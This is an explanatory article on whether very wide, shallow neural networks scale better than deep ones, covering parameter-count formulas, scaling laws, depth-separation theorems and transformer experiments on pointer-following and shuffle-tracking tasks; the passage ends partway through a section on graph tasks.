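# Width versus depth in scaling neural networks: could very wide, shallow networks scale better than deep ones?

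## What width and depth mean, and what the case for width claims

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which transforms them. The network's width is how many numbers each layer handles at once, and its depth is how many layers it has. Increasing either adds capacity but takes more memory and arithmetic, so a designer with limited computing resources has to choose a mix. Some researchers argue that growth should go mainly into width, perhaps with the number of layers hardly changing. Others object that no practical amount of width can replace what sequential layers do.

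### Neurons, layers and transformers

The smallest unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the output. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same input. Neurons in the same layer cannot use each other's results; only the next layer can. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can.

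Width, written m, is the number of values a layer passes on. Depth, written ℓ, is the number of layers the network applies one after another. The aspect ratio, m/ℓ, is high for a wide, shallow network and low for a narrow, deep one.

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of m numbers, for each one. Each of its layers has two parts. The attention part lets a token's vector take in information from other tokens' vectors, through a weighted average whose weights depend on the content, as the lecture notes *Transformers* describe it. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately, usually expanding the m numbers to 4m neurons and shrinking the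 result back to m. This expansion causes some confusion about how wide models are. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a width of 12,288, but writers who count the inner neurons put it at 49,152.

A residual connection adds each part's output to its input, so a vector x becomes x + f(x). Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), an engineering college, picture this as a stream that runs through the whole network, with the attention and feed-forward parts adding to it. Width is the number of entries in the vector that forms this stream, and depth is the number of layers that update it in turn. A forward pass is one run from input to output, through every layer once. A language model makes at least one forward pass for each token it writes.

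### What a given shape costs

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the parameter count that most later work uses. Attention needs four square tables of weights with m² entries each. The feed-forward part needs one table from m values to 4m and another back again, which makes 8m². One layer therefore holds about 12m² parameters, and the whole stack holds

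N ≈ 12 × m² × ℓ.

The count leaves out the vocabulary tables, which translate between tokens and vectors. It is proportional to the depth and to the square of the width, m, so doubling the width quadruples the parameters. The same number of parameters would allow four times as many layers at the original width.

Training compute follows from the parameter count. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass costs about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. The total is

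C ≈ 6 × N × training tokens.

A pair of shapes from Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, shows how much freedom these formulas leave. About 8 billion parameters can take the form of 10 very wide layers or 80 narrower ones. (Their abstract gives the deep network a width of 2,048, which would make only about 4 billion parameters; the body of the paper has roughly 2,900.)

| | Wide and shallow | Narrow and deep |
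|---|---|---|
| Width (m) | 8,192 | 2,896 |
| Layers (ℓ) | 10 | 80 |
| Aspect ratio (m/ℓ) | 819 | 36 |
| Parameters in all layers | 8.05 billion | 8.05 billion |
| Parameters in one layer | 805 million | 101 million |
| Feed-forward neurons in total | about 328,000 | about 927,000 |
| Two vocabulary tables for 50,257 tokens | 823 million | 291 million |

The deep network has nearly three times as many feed-forward neurons, but each has only about a third as many inputs. By the formula, training either network on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations. The match is not exact, because the factor of 6 ignores the arithmetic attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. By the fuller formula of Kaplan and colleagues, when the text is 8,192 tokens long, this adds about 8% to the forward pass's basic computation for the wide network and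 24% for the deep one. The vocabulary tables, however, add more computation to the wide network, since they grow with width and not with depth.

The figure of 12 also changes in newer designs. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, describes three tables in the feed-forward part of many current models, compared with two in the older design. With an inner layer of 4m neurons, the third table raises the total to 16m² per layer, though designers often resize the inner layer to compensate. A mixture of experts is a layer with many parallel feed-forward networks, only a few of which run for each token, so the parameter count can rise many times over while the arithmetic per token hardly changes. "Width" needs a further definition for such models, because the experts add neurons without widening the stream.

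### Loss and scaling laws

Researchers mostly compare shapes by their loss, the error in predicting the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats, and the reported loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten, and lowering the loss by 0.1 nats raises that probability by about a tenth of its value. Part of the loss is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable, and the rest is called the reducible loss.

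A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with ample data, the loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They deliberately left width and depth out of the formula as separate variables because they concluded that shape matters very little within wide limits. In their tests, a network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600.

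Under the same law, lowering the loss by 3% through size alone takes about 50% more parameters, so a difference that looks negligible on a graph of loss can be worth a good deal of money. This is one reason the question of width versus depth has come back. *Gemstones* (2025) provides more than 4,000 saved models of many shapes, along with scaling laws that treat width and depth separately and estimate the best aspect ratio for a given budget. It also warns that the choice of which training runs to fit can change the slope of such a law considerably.

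### Three claims under one slogan

"Wider, not deeper" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others:

- (a) Width should grow faster than depth as budgets increase.
- (b) Depth can stay nearly fixed while width takes all the growth.
- (c) The models that companies and laboratories build already grow this way.

Fahim and Karim defend claim (a). They propose that the best width grows as compute to the power 0.34 and the best depth as compute to the power 0.12, and that adding layers beyond a critical depth increases the loss. The natural alternative is to increase width and depth in proportion, keeping the aspect ratio fixed. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) describes this as a common strategy that existing theory could not show to be the best use of compute. The table below shows the result of making a network with 32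 layers of width 4,096 (about 6.4 billion parameters) a hundred times larger under each rule.

| Rule | Width | Layers | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 4,096 | 32 | 128 |
| Width and depth grow in proportion | about 19,000 | about 149 | 128 |
| Width grows faster, in Fahim and Karim's ratio | about 29,000 | about 64 | about 450 |
| Depth stays fixed | about 41,000 | 32 | 1,280 |

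So claim (a) still allows depth to double here, and with enough growth it allows any depth. The exponents may be unreliable, because the derivation in Fahim and Karim's appendix assumes no penalty for excess depth. The loss then depends on shape only through m²ℓ, so it cannot favour one shape over another of the same size. With their constants, their final formula gives an exponent of about 0.28 for both width and depth. Their case for width therefore depends on their 30 training runs, which reach about 7 billion parameters.

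Claim (b) is stronger, and its clearest support comes from outside language modeling. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) studies transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. Across four sizes between 10 and 100 million parameters, the best aspect ratio grew roughly as the square root of N. Since N is proportional to m²ℓ, this is what happens when width grows and depth stays fixed. The paper also found that if the fixed depth is poorly chosen, a family of models that grows only in width can improve smoothly and still have a higher loss than the best attainable at every size. Advice to hold depth fixed therefore needs to specify the number of layers. These small models also span only a tenfold range in size, which is a limited basis for predictions about networks thousands of times larger.

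Liu and Gore (2026) reject both (a) and (b) in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They split the loss into a width part and a depth part and conclude that width and depth should grow together, at an aspect ratio of about 64 for the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained in 2022. However, they estimate that any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss. The 80-layer network in the earlier example would therefore do nearly as well as the best shape, but the 10-layer one is far outside this range.

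Claim (c) can be checked against the record, and even advocates of width disagree with the slogan on it. Fahim and Karim write that depth has grown faster than width across model generations, citing the 96 layers of GPT-3 and the 118 of Google's PaLM. This is hard to reconcile with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers of width 1,600, so GPT-3 doubled the depth and multiplied the width by almost eight. Liu and Gore find several model families clustered around their constant ratio. In any case, what builders choose is poor evidence about the optimum, because they also choose shapes that run fast on their hardware.

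### The objection from composition

The main argument against width is that depth composes simple steps into complex ones. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of the only country that borders Portugal is". It can look up the country, Spain, and then Spain's capital. The second lookup needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer. A wider layer can perform more lookups at once, but not one that depends on the result of another in the same layer.

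A network could instead store the answer to each combined question directly, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 100 kinds of relation there are 10,000 chains of two steps and a million chains of three, so a network that replaces steps with stored answers may need a width that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Mathematicians have proved results of this type, called depth separations, for particular functions that a deep network can compute with a modest number of units but a shallower one can compute only at enormous width. Many people believe that depth adds computational power, and the University of Amsterdam's *a new theory sheds light on the shallow structure of the brain* (2023) gives this supposed power as the reason for the trend toward deeper architectures.

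Fahim and Karim answer that depth separations concern worst-case functions, and that ordinary language may contain few of them. This is a fair reply to the theorems, but it leaves open how many steps ordinary language needs. Their results may also depend on how they trained their networks. They used a standard arrangement of the layers, and they concede that methods for stabilising deep networks could raise the critical depth. *Depth Memory* (2026) offers some support for this possibility. With its modified design, networks of 1.6 billion parameters kept improving as they became deeper and narrower, whereas networks of 400 million parameters did best at moderate aspect ratios.

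The writer Taylor Lunt took the objection further in 2025, arguing that language models are already too wide to think deeply because their size lets them store patterns instead of forming general ideas. Lunt and the advocates of width are partly talking about different quantities. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. If one token in a thousand depends on a long chain of steps, and a shallow network gives the right answer one hundredth of the probability that a deep one does, the average loss rises by less than 0.005 nats. At the largest size Fahim and Karim tried, their wide network had a loss 0.12 nats lower than their deep one, a margin large enough to hide such a failure.

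## Functions that depth builds cheaply and width cannot

A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. Cybenko and others proved this result, the universal approximation theorem, around 1989, but it puts no limit on the width required. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, point out that the necessary size can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes such networks impractical. The mathematical case for depth therefore rests on depth separations, results showing that some functions need far fewer neurons in a deeper network.

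### A zigzag that doubles with every layer

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, proved a separation of this kind by counting straight lines. The proof uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons whose nonlinear function is σ(z) = max(0, z). As its single input varies, such a unit traces two straight lines that meet at one bend. The tent map T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two units produce it on this interval:

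T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½).

Up to ½ the second unit outputs zero and the slope is 2. Beyond ½ the slope is 2 − 4 = −2.

A second layer can apply the same map to the result. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second layer's output traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and the output traces another tent. T(T(x)) therefore has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so k layers of two units give 2^k.

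A single hidden layer can only add its units together. Each unit has one bend, and the sum can bend only where a unit does, so w units give at most w + 1 pieces. For k = 20, the zigzag has 1,048,576 pieces. The deep network computes it with 40 units and about 120 parameters, whereas a single hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575 units and over three million parameters.

The shallow network does badly even if some error is allowed. Telgarsky places 2^k evenly spaced points on the interval and labels them 0 and 1 in alternation. The deep network gets every point right, but he shows that a function with t pieces gets at least (2^k − 4t)/(3 × 2^k) of them wrong. For k = 20, a network with 100,000 units in one layer gets at least 20% of the points wrong.

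Intermediate depths are more relevant to the dispute about scaling, since nobody proposes language models with one layer. A layer with 2^j units can do the work of j tents, which gives these costs for the same zigzag:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from adding the second layer, and adding more after the tenth saves nothing. If the target keeps getting harder, a network of fixed depth eventually needs very wide layers. With 32 layers, a zigzag of 320 doublings takes about 1,000 units per layer, and one of 640 doublings takes about a million. But 32 layers are enough unless the function is very deeply nested.

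Telgarsky acknowledges that the result covers only a special family of functions with extreme slopes. At k = 20, changing the input by a millionth moves the output across its full range. *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth* (Bresler and Nagaraj, 2020) determines how well networks of each depth can represent certain classes of functions. Its results support the general view that deeper networks are better at representing less smooth functions.

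### Round functions and nested functions

When a function has many inputs, adding one hidden layer can exponentially reduce the width needed to approximate it. Eldan and Shamir, in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), constructed a function that depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin and oscillates as that distance grows. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it using a number of units that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, d. The first layer approximates the square of each input, the squares add up to the squared distance, and the second layer approximates the oscillation as a function of that sum. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's output varies along only one direction, so the network has to combine units in many directions to approximate a spherical pattern, and the width it needs grows exponentially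 with d.

Their proof uses an unusual distribution of inputs, with a heavy tail of very distant points. Such inputs are not essential, since *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (2026) proves an exponential separation for certain functions of distance under the ordinary Gaussian distribution. The separation may still require some roughness in the function. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, cites a result of Hsu and colleagues that, for inputs spread evenly over a cube, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate a function to any fixed accuracy if the function's slope stays below a fixed limit.

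In *Why and When Can Deep*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) instead study functions with a plausible structure, called compositional functions, which combine simple functions in a hierarchy. In their main example, four functions each combine two of the eight inputs, two more combine those results, and a last one gives the output. To approximate a function of d inputs with an error of ε, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−d/s) units, where s measures how smooth the function is. A deep network with the same tree structure as the function needs only about (d − 1) × ε^(−2/s), because each part approximates a function of just two inputs. With eight inputs, s = 1 and an error of 0.1, this is 100 million units against 700, ignoring constant factors.

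The comparison is uneven because the shallow figure is the best possible guarantee for all smooth functions of eight inputs, most of which have no hierarchy. It doesn't show that every hierarchical function is hard for a shallow network. For example, adding eight positive numbers fits the tree, and a single unit can do it. Poggio and colleagues write that it seems natural to assume that shallow networks need exponentially many units here, and they point to specific examples such as Telgarsky's. The tree is also not very deep, since a binary tree over 4,096 inputs has only 12 levels.

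### Why proofs about deeper networks are rare

None of these results compares, say, 30 layers with 60. For years, the known exponential separations were either between one and two hidden layers or between a fixed depth and a depth that grows with the problem. Vardi and Shamir explained part of the reason. They showed that, under mild assumptions, proving a separation between three hidden layers and some larger fixed number would also settle a long-open question about threshold circuits, which are networks whose units output only 0 or 1. When the shallower network has five or more hidden layers, the natural-proofs barrier applies, which means that most known methods of proof cannot work if secure pseudorandom functions exist. Vardi and Shamir also found that a fixed depth beyond two hidden layers gives no essential advantage on the kinds of function used in the earlier proofs, which depend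 on distance or on a single input. The lack of theorems separating larger fixed depths was therefore weak evidence against depth, since such theorems would have been hard to prove even if true.

Safran closed this gap in August 2026 by relaxing one of the assumptions. For every fixed number of layers, there is a function that requires an exponentially wider network if one layer is removed. With 60 inputs, ten hidden layers can compute such a function at a width of 13 million times a constant, while nine hidden layers need a width above 10^15 to get the average squared error below 1/24.

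The proof builds the hard function recursively, from 2^d small copies of the previous one. Each unit in the first layer bends along a flat surface, and Safran places the copies so that no flat surface can cut more than d of them. If the network is too narrow, the first layer's bends miss most of the copies. On those copies, the second layer alone could do everything the first layer does, so the network effectively has one fewer layer, and the argument repeats.

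To fit the copies in, Safran needs an enormous range of scales, roughly 2 to the power d³. For ten inputs, that number has about 300 digits, even before including the theorem's constants. The range can be reduced only by using a steeper function or demanding stricter accuracy. It remains an open question whether one layer can matter so much at ordinary scales, and trained networks work with numbers of limited range and precision.

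### What it costs to make a network narrow

A fair comparison also has to include functions that wide networks can compute with few units and narrow ones cannot. Lu, Pu and colleagues, in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (2017), proved that narrow networks need polynomially more units to match some wide ones. They left open whether some wide networks require exponentially more, which would have made width as hard to replace as depth.

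Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that a narrow, deeper network can approximate any ReLU network of width m and depth ℓ. The narrow network's width is only about five times the number of inputs, and it has about m²ℓ² parameters, compared with about m²ℓ in the original, ignoring logarithmic factors. It packs all the values of a wide layer into the digits of a single number. It then uses Telgarsky's tent map to extract the values one at a time, and computes the neurons of the original layer one after another.

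Removing depth can require exponentially more parameters, while removing width increases the number only by a modest factor. But the narrow network is impractically slow, because its depth is also of order m²ℓ². Replacing three layers of width 1,000 takes some nine million layers, which have to run in sequence. The packed number also needs enough digits to hold a thousand values. Vardi and colleagues can keep the weights small, but this increases the number of parameters by a further factor of about m × ℓ. Width also has a hard minimum, because a network narrower than its number of inputs cannot approximate every function, however deep it is.

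### Whether training can find such functions

The results above concern what a network can compute with ideal weights. Training has to find those weights in small steps, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, argue that it may fail on exactly the functions where depth has the largest advantage. Their main example is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on for n rounds. The network must tell points in the remaining pieces from points in the gaps. A deep network can fold the pieces on top of one another, level by level, much as the tent map does, while a shallow one needs exponentially many units to classify every point correctly.

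A shallow network's accuracy depends on where the gap points lie. If most come from the large early gaps, it classifies most of them correctly. If all come from the smallest gaps, it does little better than chance, and so does a trained deep network. Training fails because a new network has its bends at random places, and with enough rounds the remaining pieces are so short that almost certainly no bend falls inside one. The network is then a straight line on each piece, so the effects of the positive and negative examples cancel and the gradient is close to zero.

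Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that for any width, at sufficient depth, some distribution has all three of the following properties:

- A network of that depth and width 10 can fit it perfectly.
- A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units.
- Gradient training of the deep network very probably ends with an error of one half.

They also trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor pattern with five levels. When the negative points were spread evenly over the levels, deeper networks were more accurate and used their parameters better. As more of the negative points were moved to the finest level, the accuracy of even the best five-layer networks dropped sharply. On one of the other patterns, the Sierpinski triangle, the effect disappeared for wide networks. They conjecture that gradient training of a deep network fails wherever shallow networks barely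 beat chance. If that is right, depth in practice improves on partial solutions that a shallow network could also reach, so shallow models should be somewhat worse but not useless.

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) has since proved that training can exploit depth when the target can be learned in intermediate steps. The inputs are d values of +1 or −1. The simplest target adds up products of pairs, products of fours, products of eights and so on up to the product of all d, with each level weighted equally. A network with about log₂ d layers learns this target in polynomial time, starting with the pairs, then multiplying them to get the fours, and so on. Networks of polynomial width and any fixed depth still have substantial error as d grows.

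The result requires the shallow networks to have bounded weights and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLUs, and the deep network to learn one layer at a time by a special procedure. It rules out the idea that a deep network can learn a function only if a shallow one could approximate it well. It does not refute the conjecture, because a shallow network can still learn the lower levels and so do much better than chance.

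### In transformers, width limits what depth can add

The networks in these proofs have no attention, so they leave out the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) uses a quantity called separation rank to measure how well attention layers can combine this information. If the tokens of a text are split into two halves, a function that is a product of one factor for each half treats the halves independently. The separation rank of a function is the smallest number of such products that add up to it, so a high rank means that the output depends on the two halves jointly and in a complicated way.

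The analysis omits the ReLUs and normalisation steps to make the mathematics tractable. Each attention layer then multiplies three copies of its input, so ℓ layers give a polynomial of degree 3^ℓ. As long as ℓ is below log₃ m, where m is the network's width, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly as 3^ℓ, and a shallower network would need a double-exponential increase in width to match it. Above that depth, the size of an m-number vector limits how much mixing between tokens the network can represent. The logarithm then grows only as m × ℓ, so an extra 10% of width contributes about as much as an extra 10% of depth.

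They then trained ordinary transformers, with the missing parts restored, at seven depths from 6 to 48 layers and sizes from 1 million to 600 million parameters. When they compared networks of equal size, the deeper one was no better at first and sometimes worse, and it pulled ahead only when both were large enough. The width at which this happened grew exponentially with depth. Their fit was

ln m = 5.039 + 0.0555 × ℓ,

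which they treat as the best shape. Each doubling of the width then justifies about 12 more layers. Applied to the GPT-3 family, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Layers × width as built | Layers × width by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 42 × 1,550 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 54 × 3,150 |
| 13 billion | 40 × 5,140 | 60 × 4,200 |
| 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 80 × 13,500 |
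| 1 trillion | none | 95 × 30,100 |

The formula supports the claim that width should grow faster than depth. From 13 billion to a trillion parameters, width rises about sevenfold and depth by little more than half. But the formula does not support very shallow networks. At 8 billion parameters, the size of the two networks compared earlier, it gives about 56 layers of width 3,450, which is much closer to the 80-layer network than to the 10-layer one. It also implies that all the smaller GPT-3 models were too shallow.

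The theorem gives these numbers only limited support. At the width of GPT-3, log₃ m is under 9 layers, while the fit gives 79. The experiments confirm that the useful depth grows with the logarithm of the width, but at about 20 times the theorem's rate. The theorem also doesn't explain why too much depth should make a network worse rather than just fail to improve it. The fit has two free constants and is based on six transition points, and the trillion-parameter network is more than 1,600 times the size of the largest one Levine and colleagues trained. They put the uncertainty at about 20% of the predicted size for a depth of 100 layers, but that assumes the formula still holds at that scale.

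Their defence of the simplified model is also incomplete. They cite an experiment in which a transformer that ran all its attention layers before all its feed-forward layers had a loss only about 0.01 nats higher than one with the normal arrangement. This shows that the order of the layers matters little, but the transformer still had its feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters.

### A small vocabulary wastes width

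The later paper *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?* (Wies, Levine and colleagues, 2021) found a second limit on width, at the input. If the vocabulary has only 257 tokens, the vectors in the input table span at most 257 independent directions, however many numbers each one contains. In the simplified model, the logarithm of the separation rank grows as depth times either the width or the rank of the table (its number of independent directions), whichever is smaller. Widening the network beyond that rank adds almost nothing to this measure, while deepening it still helps.

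They tested this on text by comparing networks of 24 and 48 layers, with between 5 and 110 million parameters and vocabularies of 257, 500 and 2,000 tokens. The smaller the vocabulary, the smaller the size at which the deeper network overtook the shallower one. With 500 tokens, this happened when the 24-layer network reached a width of about 408. A smaller vocabulary also changes how much text the model processes, so they repeated the test with 2,000 tokens and an embedding table of rank 500. The crossover came at a width of 504, almost exactly as the theory predicts.

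This could explain an earlier finding by Henighan and colleagues that the best models for images and mathematics were about ten times deeper, relative to their width, than those for language. Wies and colleagues attribute the difference to small vocabularies, such as 256 pixel intensities, rather than to images inherently needing depth. They found that a bottleneck can hurt performance in language models too. When they cut the rank of the embedding table to 16 in a network of width 680, the network did no better than an ordinary one 25% smaller. They also estimate that T5-11B, a Google model with a narrow stream and very large attention layers, could have done as well with about 45% fewer parameters.

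Most language models have vocabularies much larger than their width, so the limit seldom applies to them. It could apply if models kept a fixed depth and grew only in width. A 32-layer transformer becomes wider than a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens at about 970 billion parameters. Designers could enlarge the vocabulary, but that would add parameters to the embedding tables, which already grow with width.

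### From special functions to natural data

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has the kind of hierarchical structure that Poggio and colleagues studied. Such a function has a circuit made of polynomially many small gates, each of which reads only a few values. The function is therefore a composition of simple ones, and some deep network of polynomial size can approximate it. This applies to predicting text if doing so well is computationally feasible.

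However, the theorem limits the total number of gates, while the number of layers a network needs depends on the length of the longest chain of gates. Some circuits are wide and shallow, so the theorem is compatible with a language that needs 10 layers and with one that needs 1,000. It also doesn't guarantee that learning will succeed. Danhofer and colleagues note that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions with small circuits cannot be learned efficiently from examples of inputs and outputs alone. Learning becomes much easier when the examples include intermediate results, as they do when a writer spells out the reasoning.

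The separations refute any general claim that a modest increase in width can replace depth, but they don't show how often ordinary text requires long chains of dependent steps. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz observe that on real data deeper networks usually do better while shallower ones still do well, which suggests that long chains account for only part of the loss. Tasks with a known number of steps allow a more direct test, because we can count the steps that a fixed number of layers must carry out.

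## Problems that need many steps in sequence

A forward pass applies the same number of layers to every question, easy or hard. Only later layers can use a layer's result, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps one pass can carry out, however wide the network is. The limit can be higher than one step per layer, because a network can replace some long chains of steps with much shorter ones.

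### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Computer scientists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. In a threshold circuit, each gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, so it can count thousands of inputs in a single step. This lets even shallow threshold circuits multiply, divide and sort. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve at a fixed depth, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

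Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers solves only problems in TC⁰, even if its width grows as a polynomial of the text's length. A layer consists of sums, products and comparisons, and threshold circuits can do each of these at a fixed depth. A fixed number of layers then makes a deeper circuit, but still one of fixed depth. (The theorem assumes limited numerical precision and weights that a simple procedure can generate.)

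It is less certain which problems this rules out. Most specialists believe that two standard examples lie outside TC⁰: deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of shuffles. Nobody has proved this for either problem, so the usual statement that transformers "cannot" solve them in one pass depends on that belief.

TC⁰ is also defined over inputs of unlimited length. A network with 32 layers might handle every input it receives in practice, so how quickly the required depth grows with input length matters more for the choice between width and depth.

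### Following pointers by doubling

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that seems to need one step after another. The network reads a sequence of letters such as

b a e b c a b e b d e a

and starts from the last letter, a. One hop means going to the previous occurrence of the same letter and moving one place to the right. The previous a is the sixth letter, so the first hop lands on the b after it. The previous b is the fourth letter, so the second hop lands on c. The k-hop task asks for the letter after k hops.

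A network that made one hop per layer would need about k layers, but a much shallower one is enough:

1. In the first layer, every position fetches the letter just before it.
2. In the second, every position finds the latest place where that preceding letter matches its own letter. This gives it a pointer one hop back.
3. In the third, every position reads the pointer stored at the place it points to, which gives it a pointer two hops back.
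4. Each further layer does the same with the new pointers, so the distance doubles to four hops, eight hops and so on.

Sanford and colleagues adjust the method for values of k that are not powers of two, and prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers of small constant width are enough to follow k hops for any k. By this formula, 32 layers could follow more than two billion hops if the text were long enough. The method does more total work than a step-by-step search because every position computes its pointers whether or not the answer depends on them, but transformers do this extra work in parallel.

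They then trained small transformers of width 128 on random sequences of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with up to 16 hops.

| Layers | Most hops by the formula | Hops the trained networks learned well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 31 | 16 (the most they tested) |

The trained networks could follow somewhat fewer hops than the formula gives, but each extra layer doubled the number. Their attention patterns also matched the pointers in the proof, so training had found much the same method. This is encouraging after the Cantor-set results, where training failed to find the deep solution. Training likely succeeded here partly because the data included easy cases of one and two hops, which the network could learn first.

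Doubling the width to 256 helped about as much as adding one layer, but it took far more parameters. Starting from five layers of width 128, an extra layer raises the number of parameters from 1.0 to 1.2 million, whereas doubling the width raises it to 4.0 million. The test also favoured width, because even the narrower networks had more numbers in each vector than there were letters in the sequence. Sanford and colleagues suggest that this let shallow networks memorise much of the sequence and work on it inside the feed-forward parts.

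The argument that the k-hop task needs at least about log k layers assumes another unproved statement, the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. The conjecture is that if many computers each hold a small part of a large graph and exchange messages in rounds, they need on the order of log N rounds to distinguish a single ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points each. Such computers can simulate a transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds, so a much shallower solution to the k-hop task would contradict the conjecture. But this argument applies only if the width multiplied by the number of attention heads is well below k, so it does not rule out a shallower solution in a very wide network.

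### What width would have to pay

The same idea of doubling works for shuffles. To combine a thousand of them, a network can first combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and reach the total after ten rounds. More generally, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length n can recognise every regular language. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading from left to right. Their construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, so 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

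They prove a similar result for finding routes through a graph, with 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n points. A network with 32 layers could handle 128 points, but the construction also adds n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points. In theory, 80 layers would allow two billion points, but the blank tokens required would be far more than any computer could process. Doubling saves layers here by doing an enormous amount of work in parallel.

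If depth stays fixed and the usual conjectures hold, no polynomial increase in width can solve these problems at every length. To see how this works out in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects. The network had to give the combined result after every shuffle, and they recorded the longest sequence on which it was still at least 95% accurate. One group of networks had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. The results fitted two simple formulas:

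layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8 (at width 512)

n = 7.2 × log₂ m − 41.7 (at 6 layers)

Doubling the length thus takes about five more layers, while doubling the width adds only about seven shuffles. The formulas imply these requirements:

| Shuffles | Layers needed at width 512 | Width needed with 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | about 1,000 |
| 60 | 13 | about 18,000 |
| 120 | 17 | about 6 million |
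| 300 | 24 | about 200 trillion |

For 60 shuffles, the deeper network would have about 41 million parameters and the wider one about 23 billion. The last column is mostly extrapolation, since the second formula comes from four widths, none above 1,024, and a good fit to four points is weak evidence for a law. Still, the formula would have to be very wrong for width to be competitive on this task. The researchers also kept the best of several training runs for each shape, so the figures describe what a shape can learn when training goes well.

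Shuffling is an extreme case, because every step can change the answer completely. Many everyday tracking problems are easier. For example, finding where a character in a story is now only requires the last mention of that character moving, which a single attention layer can look up.

### Tasks where enough width replaces depth

The argument from the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture fails once a network is wide enough. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) studied such networks in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*. They gave the network one token for each of a graph's n points, containing a list of that point's connections. If the width grows in proportion to n, two attention layers can distinguish one ring from two for any n. These ring graphs have only n connections, so attention can gather all of them into a single vector, and the feed-forward part can compute the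 answer from that vector. A version with slightly more width and some randomness can decide whether any given graph is connected.

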